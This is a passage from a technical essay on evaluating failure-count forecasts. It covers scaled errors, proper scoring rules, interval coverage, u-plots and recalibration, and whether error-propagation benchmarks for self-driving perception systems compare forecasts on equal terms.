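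### Comparison with a simple baseline

Another way to give an error a scale is to compare it with the error of a very simple forecast. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Its denominator comes from the fitting window, where the analyst "forecasts" each count by repeating the one before it:

MASE = MAE in the held-out windows / MAE of repeating the previous count in the fitting window

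Common error measures were tested on three real series, including monthly lubricant sales that were zero in some months. Only the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was usable on all three, since the others gave infinite or undefined values. As with mean absolute error, the best forecast under MASE is the median, because the denominator of MASE doesn't depend on the model.

For a system whose reliability is improving, MASE can also make a forecast look better than it is. In the Goel-Okumoto example, the expected counts in the five 20-hour windows before hour 100 fall from 18.1 to 8.1. Repeating the previous count, which is the baseline for MASE, misses by about 4.5 on average in those windows, partly because the counts are still large and partly because they are falling. In the next window, from hour 100 to hour 120, the same method misses by about 3.3. Its MASE is therefore about 0.74, which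 wrongly suggests a 26 percent improvement on the baseline.

Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, point out that when scaled errors are averaged over several series, a series on which the baseline happened to do very well has a tiny denominator and can dominate the average. They divide the model's MAE by the baseline's on each series and combine the ratios with a weighted geometric mean. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defends MASE because it fits the standard statistical tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, while various other measures do not.

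For a failure record, the simplest safeguard is to score the model and the baseline on the same held-out windows. The choice of baseline matters. In the worked example, the true model's MAE is 65 percent lower than the MAE of a constant rate fitted to all 100 hours, but only about 37 percent lower than the MAE of a forecast that repeats the last 20-hour count.

Pan and colleagues compare their triggering model with the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz growth curves and a constant rate. In four scenarios they injected errors throughout the run, and all the models did about equally well. In the other three they injected errors only from second 50 to 100 and from second 150 to 200, and the triggering model's MAE was much lower. But in those three scenarios, errors were injected throughout the held-out window, from second 180 to 200, and during only 80 of the 180 seconds used for fitting. If errors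 occurred only during injection, a constant rate would forecast 44 percent of the expected count, while repeating the count from seconds 160 to 180 would be right on average. Pan and colleagues did not include this model-free forecast, so it is unclear how much of the triggering model's advantage comes from modeling error propagation.

### Pooling modules and scenarios

A single average over several modules gives more weight to some than to others, and the weights depend on the score. Take three modules with Poisson counts and a perfect forecast for each:

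| Expected count | Absolute error | Squared error | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 10 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 7.97 | 100 | 1.00 |

The busiest module accounts for 72 percent of the pooled absolute error and 90 percent of the pooled squared error. A model could therefore badly misjudge the quietest module and still have an excellent pooled score, which would be a serious flaw if that module's failures were the ones that cause crashes. Percentage errors give more weight to quiet modules, because even a forecast of the true expected count typically misses a small count by a much larger percentage than a large one.

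Deviance is about equally noisy for every module, which makes it the best of these scores for pooling. But it penalizes the same percentage error more in busier modules. If every forecast is 20 percent too high, the expected deviance rises by 0.02 for the quietest module and by 3.5 for the busiest. This is reasonable for a measure of evidence, because a 20 percent error is much easier to detect among 100 failures than among one or two. But deviance doesn't measure which module matters most for safety. Scoring each module and scenario separately avoids the problem, and Pan and colleagues report their MAEs by scenario.

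Forecasts for modules may also have to add up to the forecast for the system. Means always add up, but medians generally do not. Suppose ten independent modules each have a Poisson count with a mean of 0.5. The best forecast under MAE is 0 for each module but 5 for the system. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives a similar example with two continuous quantities, each with a mean of 2. Their medians add up to 3.356, but the median of their sum is 3.672. The paper recommends squared error for forecasts that must add up, and accepts MAE only if the distributions are symmetric.

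### Subtracting a reference score

When the noise floor makes up most of every score, two models can score nearly the same even if one is much better. *Assessing model prediction performance for the expected cumulative number of recurrent events* (Bouaziz, 2023) offers a way to remove the floor. The paper applies it to patients who return to the hospital repeatedly, but it could equally be applied to cars in a fleet.

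The score starts from the squared difference between each patient's observed number of events by time t and the number the model expects for that patient. Some patients leave the study early, so Bouaziz gives each recorded event a weight of one divided by the probability that a patient is still under observation at that point. Events late in the study count for more, to make up for those nobody was there to record. The expected score then splits into two parts:

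MSE(t) = average of (true expected count − model's expected count)² + A(t)

The first part measures how wrong the model is, and the second, A(t), is the same for every model. The result does not require Poisson counts. In a simulation where two patient characteristics affected the event rate, Bouaziz scored a model that ignored both. At time 2.5, A(t) still made up about 84 percent of that model's score.

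Bouaziz therefore subtracts the model's score from that of a reference model, typically one that ignores all individual characteristics:

score = MSE(reference) − MSE(model)

A(t) cancels, and a positive result means that the model performs better than the reference. With 50 patients for fitting and 1,000 for testing, a correctly specified model using both characteristics scored 26.3 on average at time 2, while the same kind of model using only one characteristic scored 10.1.

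The reference sets the zero point but doesn't affect the ranking. In the worked example, with the constant rate as the reference, Goel-Okumoto scores 35.2 and Musa-Okumoto 34.6. A better reference would lower both scores by the same amount, leaving the gap at 0.6. Random variation in the counts cancels exactly only when expected scores are compared. On a single count y, the squared errors of forecasts x₁ and x₂ differ by (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 2y), which depends on y, so an average over a few runs remains uncertain.

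The same subtraction works for Poisson deviance but not for MAE. A forecast that is one failure too high adds exactly 1 to the expected squared error, whatever the mean. But it adds 0.52 to the expected absolute error when the true mean is 0.5, 0.17 when it is 10 and 0.05 when it is 100. Subtraction can't remove the effect of noise from the absolute error. The difference between two MAEs still shows which forecast was closer on average, but its size depends on the noise as well as the models.

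### The case for MAE

MAE has the advantage of being measured in failures, so an engineer can understand "off by 2.5 failures on average" without training in statistics. The square root of the MSE is also in failures, but people often misread it as the average absolute error.

MAE is also less sensitive than MSE to extreme results. *Error measures* shows this by changing one month of the alternating demand series from 10 to 20. The MAE rises from 1 to 1.8 for the constant forecast and from 0.5 to 1.5 for the alternating forecast, so the alternating forecast still has the lower error. The MSE rises from 1 to 9 for the constant forecast and from 0.25 to 11.25 for the alternating forecast, which reverses the ranking. If the 20 was a typing error, or if a simulator crash filled a log with spurious failures, MAE gives the more sensible ranking.

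In a reliability test, however, the extreme runs may be genuine. Suppose that 27 of 30 runs have 4 errors in the held-out window and the other three have 44, because one error set off many more. The average count is 8. A model that forecasts 4 every time has an MAE of 4.0, and a model that forecasts 8 has an MAE of 7.2. The first model scores far better, although it predicts 120 errors over the 30 runs and 240 occur. The root mean squared errors are 12.6 and 12.0, so the second model is slightly better by that measure. MAE is less sensitive to extreme runs for the same reason that forecasting the median minimizes it, so an analyst who uses MAE to limit the effect of extreme runs will also reward forecasts of the median.

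These differences may matter less in ordinary forecasting. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study that found only small discrepancies in the average ranking of forecasting methods when the measure changed. That is some reassurance for analysts whose counts are large and fairly symmetric, but it is less help with rare or clustered failures, where the mean and the median can be far apart. In those cases, analysts need at least the signed bias alongside MAE. In the example with 30 runs, the model with the better MAE has a bias of −4, half the average count.

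## Scoring the whole forecast distribution

Absolute error, squared error and Poisson deviance all compare the observed count with a single number, the predicted count. Two models can predict the same count but give different probabilities for extreme counts. For example, under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, the chance of a window with no failures is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of thirty or more is about 1 in 4 million. Under a geometric distribution with the same mean, those chances are 9 percent and 6 percent. A manager who needs enough engineers on call for a bad week would plan differently under the two models, yet both get the same three scores in every window.

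### Overdispersion

Counts are overdispersed when their variance exceeds their mean. One cause is a failure rate that changes from window to window in ways the model leaves out. Suppose half the windows are rainy, with an expected count of 15, and half are dry, with an expected count of 5. The overall mean is 10, but the variance is 35, of which 10 comes from Poisson variation and 25 from the weather. Another cause is failures that trigger more failures. In a Hawkes process where each event directly triggers half an event on average, the variance of the count in a long window is about four times the mean.

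A common model for such counts is the negative binomial distribution. It treats the count in each window as Poisson but lets the expected count vary between windows according to a gamma distribution. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean, so a smaller k gives more scatter for the same mean. The distribution is geometric when k = 1 and approaches the Poisson as k grows.

| Count with a mean of 10 | Variance | Chance of 0 | Chance of 30 or more | 90% interval | Noise floor |
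|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 10 | 0.005% | 0.00003% | 5 to 15 | 2.50 |
| Negative binomial, k = 5 | 30 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3 to 20 | 4.29 |
| Geometric | 110 | 9.1% | 5.7% | 0 to 31 | 7.71 |

Each interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Its width and the noise floor both grow with the variance. An analyst who wrongly assumes Poisson counts will report an interval of 5 to 15 in every row. That range contains the count 70 percent of the time in the second row and only 40 percent in the third. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the MAE alone, because a predicted count of 10 is correct in all three rows.

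### Two scores for probabilities

The logarithmic score uses the probability p(y) that the model gave to the count y that occurred:

logarithmic score = −ln p(y)

The ranked probability score uses the cumulative probabilities P(x), the model's chance of x failures or fewer:

ranked probability score = Σ (P(x) − 1[y ≤ x])², summed over x = 0, 1, 2, …

The bracket is 1 if the count was x or fewer and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both scores. The manuals on RDocumentation, a site for the statistics language R, and Meyer and Paul's *scores* refer readers to *Predictive model assessment for count data*, a 2009 paper by Czado, Gneiting and Held.

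Suppose two models both predict a count of 1, one with a Poisson distribution and the other with a geometric, and the window then has exactly one failure. The Poisson gives that outcome a probability of 0.368, so its logarithmic score is 1.00. The geometric gives it 0.25, for a score of 1.39. For the ranked score, the Poisson's cumulative probabilities are 0.368, 0.736, 0.920, 0.981 and so on. The ideal values are 0, 1, 1, 1, so the score is 0.368² + 0.264² + 0.080² + 0.019² + …, or 0.21. The same sum for the geometric is 0.33. Other outcomes give these scores:

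| Observed count | Absolute error, both models | Log score, Poisson | Log score, geometric | Ranked score, Poisson | Ranked score, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.18 | 3.47 | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| 8 | 7 | 11.60 | 6.24 | 6.48 | 6.34 |

Both scores are proper, which means that no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution. The true distribution's advantage per window can be small, though. If the counts are geometric, the expected logarithmic score is 1.39 for the geometric model and 1.51 for the Poisson.

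Surprising counts affect the two scores very differently. When the count is 8, the Poisson model's logarithmic score is 5.4 points worse than the geometric model's, but its ranked score is only 0.14 worse. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the exact count that occurred, while the ranked score also improves when a forecast places probability on nearby counts. The ranked score is measured in failures, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number.

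The ranked score is also easier to use when the forecast comes from simulation, as it often does for triggering models. If an analyst simulates a window 1,000 times and never gets 12 failures, the estimated probability of 12 is zero. If 12 failures then occur, the logarithmic score is infinite, but the ranked score is still finite.

When a model supplies only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the Dawid-Sebastiani score, also on RDocumentation, needs nothing more:

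((y − μ)/σ)² + 2 ln σ

If the true mean is 10 and the true variance is 30, a forecast with both values right has an expected score of 4.40. A Poisson forecast with the right mean but a variance of 10 has an expected score of 5.30. A larger σ improves the first term but worsens the second, so a forecaster gains nothing by overstating the uncertainty.

### Coverage and the two sources of spread

A prediction interval should contain the count with a stated probability. Its coverage is the probability that it actually does, which an analyst can estimate from the share of held-out windows whose counts fall inside their intervals. A good estimate requires many windows, because intervals with a true coverage of only 70 percent still contain all of five independent counts 17 percent of the time. Width also matters, since an interval from zero to a million has excellent coverage but is too wide to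 be useful.

*Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identifies two sources of uncertainty in a forecast count. The count varies by chance even when the forecaster knows the true parameters. The parameters are also estimates, so the whole forecast distribution may be too high or too low. The "plug-in" method treats the fitted parameters as if they were true. It accounts for only the first source, so its intervals are usually too narrow.

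Tian and colleagues prove that this still matters, however much data there is, when the task is to forecast how many surviving units of a population will fail in a later window. A larger population gives a better estimate of each unit's chance of failing, but the forecaster then multiplies the remaining error by more units.

The arithmetic is simplest for a constant-rate Poisson process. After a fitting window of length τ, the count in the next Δ hours has a chance variance of λΔ. The estimated rate has a variance of λ/τ, so the predicted count has a variance of λΔ²/τ. The second variance divided by the first is

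v = Δ/τ

v does not depend on the failure rate, so testing a hundred machines instead of one gives a hundred times as many failures but leaves v unchanged. When counts are large, a plug-in upper bound meant to hold 95 percent of the time holds with probability Φ(1.645/√(1 + v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a held-out window as long as the fitting window, this probability is 88 percent. Tian and colleagues' theorem leads to the same formula, with a different v.

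Their remedy is to simulate new records from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and average the resulting forecast distributions. They call this the direct bootstrap. Two of their examples show how much it can matter:

| Record | Forecast period | Predicted count | Plug-in 90% interval | Direct-bootstrap 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 failures among 10,000 units of a product in 48 months | Next 12 months | 32 | 23 to 42 | 20 to 47 |
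| 8 cracks among 20,000 heat-exchanger tubes in 3 years | Next 7 years | 159 | 138 to 180 | 28 to 4,343 |

For the tubes, a second bootstrap method gives 23 to 1,890, so even the methods that allow for uncertain parameters disagree widely with only eight events on record. Tian and colleagues treat such upper bounds mainly as a warning of how uncertain the forecast is. In their simulations with more failures, both bootstraps came close to the intended coverage, but the plug-in method did not. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) reports similar coverage for a method that needs no bootstrap.

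Growth curves have more parameters to get wrong. For the Goel-Okumoto fit used earlier, with a = 100 and b = 0.01 at hour 100, the standard large-sample approximation gives:

| Held-out window | Predicted count | Standard deviation from chance | Standard deviation from estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 120 hours | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 to 400 hours | 35.0 | 5.9 | 22.7 |

Over 300 hours, almost all the uncertainty comes from the parameters, and a rough 90 percent interval for the Goel-Okumoto forecast runs from 0 to about 73 failures. The matching Musa-Okumoto curve predicts 66 failures for that window. A count of 66 would not be strong evidence against the Goel-Okumoto model, although it would be overwhelming evidence against the particular Goel-Okumoto curve that was fitted. A long window separates the curves well only if the data in the fitting window determine their parameters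 precisely.

### The u-plot

Software reliability researchers were testing whole forecast distributions by the 1980s. In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) offered ways to choose a model for each application instead of looking for the best model in general. Their approach fits the "prequential" principle of the statistician Philip Dawid, who argued in 1984 that a forecasting system should be judged only by the forecasts it actually issued and the outcomes that followed.

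They forecast the time to the next failure. After each failure, the analyst refits the model to all the gaps between failures so far and obtains a distribution for the next gap. When the next failure occurs, the analyst records u, the probability the model had given to a gap no longer than the one observed. A gap exactly at the predicted median gives u = 0.5, and a surprisingly short gap gives a u near zero.

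If the forecasts are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The u-plot shows, for each x from 0 to 1, the fraction of the values that are no greater than x, so a well-calibrated model's curve stays close to the diagonal. A curve above the diagonal means there were more short gaps than the model forecast, so the model is optimistic.

Suppose a model always predicts exponential gaps with a mean of 10 hours, but the true mean is 5 hours. The predicted median is 6.9 hours, and 75 percent of the actual gaps are shorter than that. The u-plot therefore passes through 0.75 at x = 0.5, and the full curve is 1 − (1 − x)².

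A u-plot can also look good when the forecasts are poor. If a model's forecasts are too optimistic in the first half of the record and too pessimistic in the second, the two errors can cancel and leave the curve near the diagonal.

The same idea works for window counts, with two changes. A large u now means more failures than expected, so the curve of an optimistic model lies below the diagonal. Because counts are whole numbers, even a perfect model doesn't give evenly spread values of u. One solution, available in the R function *pit_sample*, is to randomize u. For example, if the forecast is Poisson with a mean of 1 and the window has no failures, u is a random number between 0 and 0.368.

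### The running likelihood ratio

A u-plot judges one model at a time. To compare two, the analyst takes the probability density that each had given to the gap that occurred, divides one by the other, and multiplies the ratios together as the record grows:

ratio of A to B = Π f_A(tᵢ) / f_B(tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the length of the ith gap. Suppose A and B both predict exponential gaps, A with the correct mean of 5 hours and B with a mean of 10 hours. A gap of 2 hours multiplies the ratio by 1.64, and a gap of 12 hours multiplies it by 0.60. The natural logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.19 per failure on average, so after 20 failures the ratio is typically around 48 to 1 in favor of A.

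The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two models' total logarithmic scores, so the method applies directly to counts in successive windows. Like the logarithmic score, the ratio is sensitive to surprising counts. In the earlier example, a single window with 8 failures favors the geometric model over the Poisson by 214 to 1. A plot of the ratio over time shows whether it rose steadily or in one large jump, and a steady rise is better evidence that one model is generally better.

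### Recalibration

If a model has been wrong in the same way for a long time, an analyst can use its u-plot to correct its next forecast. The analyst draws a smooth curve G through the u-plot of past forecasts and replaces the model's next distribution F(t) with G(F(t)).

In the example of the optimistic model, F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) and G(x) = 1 − (1 − x)². Substituting F(t) for x in G gives 1 − e^(−t/5), which is the true distribution. The correction is perfect because the model's error never changed. With a real record, G is estimated from a limited number of past gaps, and the correction helps only to the extent that future errors resemble past ones. The analyst must also build G from earlier forecasts alone, or the comparison will include information from after the forecast origin.

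A thesis that Littlewood supervised, *Software reliability prediction: a multi-modelling approach*, starts from the finding that no model had predicted accurately on every data set. It recommends running several models, recalibrating them and using a program to select among them based on past accuracy. It concludes that the resulting forecasts will probably be about as accurate as those of any single predictor the user could have picked.

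These methods didn't become routine. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Littlewood (2025) replied to a researcher who had read many papers on software reliability models and found none that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. Littlewood pointed out that the tools for this comparison had existed for about forty years. He added that new growth models had long improved accuracy only very slightly, and agreed that published failure data remain scarce.

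### Waymo's disengagements, 2019

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied all three methods to 528 self-driving car disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months of testing on public roads in California. They used a toolset with eight growth models and showed the results for five, including Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto. After each disengagement, the models forecast the median number of miles to the next one.

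Most of the models were biased. Goel-Okumoto was too optimistic and two others were too pessimistic, while Musa-Okumoto had the best u-plot. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, though it made Musa-Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, the running likelihood ratio favored four recalibrated models over the recalibrated Goel-Okumoto. The forecasts from those four roughly agreed, with a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

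The study didn't score counts in held-out windows, and good forecasts of the next gap don't guarantee good forecasts of the total for the next six months. The gaps were also partly artificial because Waymo's reports gave only the disengagements and miles for each month. Zhao and colleagues placed the events at random within each month, as a Poisson process would, and repeated this to check how sensitive the results were. The data could still show that a model had the wrong trend from month to month, but any real clustering within a month was lost. A test on monthly counts would have needed no simulated times.

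Zhao and colleagues recommend growth models for planning tests but reject them for deciding whether a car is safe enough. They warn that a good forecasting record doesn't justify high confidence in the forecast made just after the latest update, which is the one a safety decision depends on. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops the argument. The disengagement rate can fall over time even if some software updates make the car worse. If the latest update makes it much worse, the forecast still continues the old trend until new failures occur. Recalibration doesn't help, because its corrections are based on forecast errors from earlier versions.

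The 2020 paper suggests that growth models could be used in safety arguments as one source of prior belief about the failure rate. The model's 99 percent bounds would then have to be reliable, but researchers have rarely tested calibration at that level, and doing so takes a lot of data. Over 528 forecasts, a correct 99 percent bound should fail about 5 times, and a bound that holds only 98 percent of the time should fail about 11 times. Chance variation in those counts is large enough that even a record as long as Waymo's would often be too short to distinguish the two.

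## What the forecast is allowed to know

A forecast's score also depends on what information the forecaster had. Someone predicting next quarter's disengagements may know how many miles the cars actually drove that quarter, or only how many the company planned. Knowing the actual mileage makes the task easier, even if the forecaster hasn't seen the disengagements. The same problem arises, less visibly, in models where errors trigger other errors, and it affects how to interpret the simulated driving tests in which such models have done well.

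### Later mileage, weather and test conditions

An ex ante forecast uses only information available at time τ. An ex post forecast also uses later values of the inputs, such as mileage or weather, but never the later failures. According to the textbook section *Forecasting with regression*, the two are the same when the inputs are known in advance from the calendar, as with public holidays.

Suppose a fleet has 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, the rate in Waymo's reports for 2017 to 2019. It plans to drive 300,000 miles next quarter but drives only 200,000, and it logs 17 disengagements. The ex ante forecast, which uses the planned mileage, is 24.9, or 7.9 too high. The ex post forecast, which uses the actual mileage, is 16.6, or 0.4 too low. The ex post error is the better test of the estimated rate, because a change in the driving schedule is not evidence about the cars. The ex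 ante error matters more to anyone who had to hire staff based on the forecast. If mileage typically differs from the plan by 20 percent, that adds a standard deviation of 5 to a forecast of 25, as much as the Poisson variation does.

For an ex ante forecast, the forecaster has to replace the unknown inputs, either by modeling them separately or by assuming values for them, according to *Forecasting*, another section of the same textbook. Hong and Meeker take the first option in *Field Failure Prediction Using Dynamic Environmental Data*. They describe the environment of products in the field with a time series model and link it to a model of when the products fail.

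Later information can also enter a forecast by accident. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of public datasets that includes the California disengagement reports. The reports give each car's mileage by month, and researchers divide by the number of days to get a daily figure. If τ is the 10th of the month, the daily mileage for the 1st to the 9th depends on how far the car drove after the 10th. Placing τ at the end of a month avoids this.

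Another of Zheng and colleagues' datasets records the number of images that a classifier gets wrong under attack. They fitted growth models with extra inputs to 90 percent of the data and predicted the rest. In these models, the expected count for an interval depends on the inputs for that interval. The experimenter chooses some inputs, such as the amount of noise added to the images. But the candidate inputs also include the F1 score, an accuracy measure computed from the classifier's output on the attacked images. Anyone who knows the later F1 scores already knows roughly how many images the classifier got wrong. Zheng and colleagues do not say which inputs the final models kept or where the later values came from.

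### Upstream errors that have not happened yet

A triggering model needs later information even if its parameters are exactly right. In Pan and colleagues' 2026 model of a self-driving car's perception system, errors in two object detectors raise the intensity of errors in the module that works out where each object is. Let G be the average number of downstream errors that one upstream error triggers, and let β be the rate at which its effect decays. Integrating the intensity from τ to τ + Δ gives

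predicted count = λ₀Δ + G(1 − e^(−βΔ)) · Σ e^(−β(τ − tᵢ)) + G · Σ [1 − e^(−β(τ + Δ − tᵢ))]

The middle term sums over the upstream errors before τ, and the last term sums over those inside the held-out window. At τ, nobody knows how many of those will occur in the window.

The forecaster can drop the last term, average it over the possible futures, or wait and fill in the upstream errors that occurred. Filling them in makes the forecast ex post. Dropping the term makes the forecast too low on average whenever upstream errors are still possible. If upstream errors arrive at a constant total rate r, the average is G · r · (Δ − (1 − e^(−βΔ))/β).

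Dropping the term causes a much larger error in a Hawkes process, where the unseen events trigger others. In the example from the first section, with a baseline of 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 1, if the intensity at τ equals its long-run average of 5, the expected count over the next 10 units of time is 50. A forecaster who includes only the baseline and the decaying effects of past events predicts 5 + 4.5 = 9.5.

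Helmstetter and Sornette studied this error in a model of earthquakes and aftershocks in *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*. They simulated a large earthquake and used the true parameters to forecast what followed, so estimation error played no part. Forecasts based only on past events were far too low more than half an hour ahead. In a separate test with five-day windows, they were always below the simulated activity.

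The opposite mistake is to add up the full expected cascade of aftershocks from every past earthquake. This counts some aftershocks twice, because those that have already happened are also in the record as earthquakes. Helmstetter and Sornette avoided both mistakes by simulating as many as 500 possible futures from the record up to τ and taking the median. The simulations also showed how widely the count could vary.

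### A steady upstream rate

Pan and colleagues' numerical example from the first section shows how little later information can be worth. The long-run downstream rate is 0.62 errors per unit of time: a baseline of 0.5, plus 0.12 from upstream errors that arrive at a total rate of 0.4 and trigger 0.3 downstream errors each on average. A window of 20 units therefore has an expected count of 12.4. Of these errors, 10 come from the baseline, 0.4 from upstream errors before τ and 2.0 from upstream errors after τ. With β = 0.3 and all parameters known, the possible forecasts compare as follows:

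| What the forecaster uses | Average forecast | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the long-run rate of 0.62 | 12.4 | 3.61 |
| Upstream errors before τ, with later ones left out | 10.4 | 4.12 |
| Upstream errors before τ, with an average over later ones | 12.4 | 3.60 |
| All upstream errors, before and after τ | 12.4 | 3.52 |

Knowing all the upstream errors reduces the forecast error by only about 2 percent compared with assuming a constant rate. About 8 upstream errors occur in the window, give or take 3, and each adds at most 0.3 to the expected downstream count. Variation in the number of upstream errors therefore typically changes the expected downstream count by less than one, while the Poisson variation around that expected count has a standard deviation of 3.5. A test under these conditions could hardly distinguish the triggering model from a constant rate, even though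 triggering is real and the model is exactly right.

Later information is useful when the upstream rate changes. If that rate tripled at τ, the expected count would rise from 12.4 to 16.4, and a forecaster with only the earlier record could not know about the change.

### The driving simulations

In *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of the model with a single camera feeding an object detector. They combined CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars, and corrupted the camera's images in three ways. Raindrops on the lens distorted the images, and a degrading sensor added noise or damaged them. The task was to forecast how many times the detector would miss an object.

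Pan and colleagues estimated the detector's baseline from separate runs without faults. They then used the record from time 0 to time 9 to forecast the count between 9 and 10. Over thirty repetitions, the triggering model's MAE was 15.3 percent lower than a constant-rate Poisson model's for distorted images, 53.5 percent lower for noisy ones and 34.2 percent lower for damaged ones. Damaged images caused the most missed objects and distorted images the fewest, so the gain did not consistently grow with the amount of triggering.

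Pan and colleagues say the Poisson model underestimates the count because it ignores triggering. That can't be the whole reason, because a constant rate fitted to a record already reflects the triggered errors in it. The forecast will be too low on average only if the rate is higher in the held-out window than in the fitting window, or if the analyst estimated the rate from fault-free runs. For the driving runs, they report neither the fault times nor the data used to estimate the Poisson rate.

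The same paper gives the schedule for a purely numerical test. Upstream errors occur every 0.05 units from time 5 to time 10, and each triggers one downstream error on average, on top of a baseline of 3 per unit. The downstream intensity is therefore 3 until time 5 and rises to about 23 soon afterwards. A constant rate fitted from 0 to 9 averages the two periods to 10.8, so it misses the next unit's expected count by about 12. Repeating the count from time 8 to 9 as the forecast would give an MAE of about 5.4, compared with 3.8 for the true model. A forecast that ignores triggering could therefore close about four-fifths of the gap in MAE between the constant rate and the true model.

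The group's *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024) extends the model to several modules per stage. Zheng and colleagues describe its data as seven 20-second scenarios. The researchers injected errors throughout some scenarios and only from second 10 to second 20 in the others. The triggering model again had a lower MAE than the Poisson models. Zheng and colleagues do not give the forecast origin, but if τ was at second 10 or later, the held-out window in the scenarios with delayed injection lay entirely within the injection period.

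For the 2026 simulations, Pan and colleagues injected errors into both detectors with probabilities meant to match published error rates in bad weather:

| Weather | Camera-based detector | Laser-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% |
| Snow | 40% | 25% |
| Rain | 55% | 50% |
| Fog | 60% | 60% |

Four scenarios represent weather that lasts for the whole run. The other three represent intermittent snow, rain or fog, with injections only from second 50 to 100 and from second 150 to 200. The triggering model had the lowest MAE in all seven scenarios, but by a large margin only in the intermittent ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that modeling propagation makes forecasts more accurate when errors arise sporadically.

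### What the injection schedule does to the comparison

In the intermittent scenarios, injection covers all of the held-out window but only 80 of the 180 seconds used for fitting. Write "on" for the downstream error rate during injection and "off" for the rate at other times. A constant rate fitted to the first 180 seconds is

(80 · on + 100 · off) / 180

and the expected count in the held-out window is 20 · on. Ignoring the few seconds that triggered errors take to build up, the forecast falls short by

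20 · (100/180) · (on − off) ≈ 11.1 · (on − off)

If the detectors' errors raise the downstream rate from 0.5 to 2 per second, the shortfall is about 17 of 40 errors. The Musa-Okumoto curve does no better, because its intensity can never rise. When the failures in the fitting window come later on average than the window's midpoint, as they would here, the maximum likelihood fit reduces to a constant rate. A Gompertz curve can rise before it falls, so it might follow part of the increase, but it has only one peak and the record has two bursts.

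The benchmarks' poor results are therefore unsurprising. The triggering model's success is harder to explain, because its detectors also have constant rates. The detectors are the first of the two stages, so no earlier module can trigger their errors. A constant rate fitted to a detector's first 180 seconds has the same flaw as one fitted to the downstream module, and averaging over possible futures would carry the resulting shortfall into the downstream forecast.

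To calculate the size of this effect in the same example, suppose the downstream baseline is 0.5 per second, evenly spaced upstream errors add 1.5 per second during injection, and β is 0.3 per second. The triggering model uses its true parameters, and the other forecasts come from the record. The expected count in the held-out window is 40.

| Forecast for seconds 180 to 200 | Information from after second 180 | Average forecast | MAE |
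|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering model, later upstream errors left out | None | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Constant rate | None | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| Triggering model, upstream errors at their average rate over 180 seconds | None | 26.1 | 14.0 |
| Repeat the count from seconds 160 to 180 | None | 39.8 | 7.1 |
| Separate rates for injection on and off | Injection schedule | 37.5 | 6.0 |
| Triggering model, actual upstream errors | Upstream errors | 40.0 | 5.0 |

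Without later information, the triggering model is either worse than the constant rate or only a little better. The record up to second 180 shows that injection is under way, but with β = 0.3 the effect of past upstream errors halves every 2.3 seconds and has almost vanished well before second 200. The version that leaves out later upstream errors would beat the constant rate only if the half-life were more than about 7 seconds. A half-life that long would fit poorly with Pan and colleagues' argument that new sensor data soon override old mistakes.

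A forecaster could also assume that upstream errors will continue at the same rate as in the last 20 seconds. The triggering model would then do about as well as it does in the last row, without using any later data. But Pan and colleagues don't describe such a rule.

Neither paper states whether its forecasts used upstream errors that occurred after τ. Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate the parameters from events before τ, substitute them into the intensity formula and integrate from τ to τ + Δ. The formula adds up all upstream errors before the current time t, so at second 195 it includes those from seconds 180 to 195. Taken literally, this makes the forecast ex post. Pan and colleagues (2022) derive the predictive intensity from observations up to the forecast origin, which suggests an ex ante forecast, but they don't specify how to treat later upstream errors. The large gain in intermittent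 weather is easiest to explain if the 2026 forecasts used upstream errors after τ.

### A comparison on equal terms

An ex post forecast can legitimately answer the conditional question of how many errors the next module should make, given these errors in the detectors. The benchmarks then need the same upstream data. One option is to estimate separate downstream rates for injection on and off, as in the table. This is a simple case of the regression form that Zheng and colleagues give for recurrent events, λ₀(t) · exp(x′β), where x holds the inputs and β here is a list of coefficients. The only input needed is a variable equal to 1 during injection and 0 otherwise.

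A closer match to the triggering model would be a regression on the number of upstream errors:

expected downstream count = a · (length of window) + c · (upstream errors in window)

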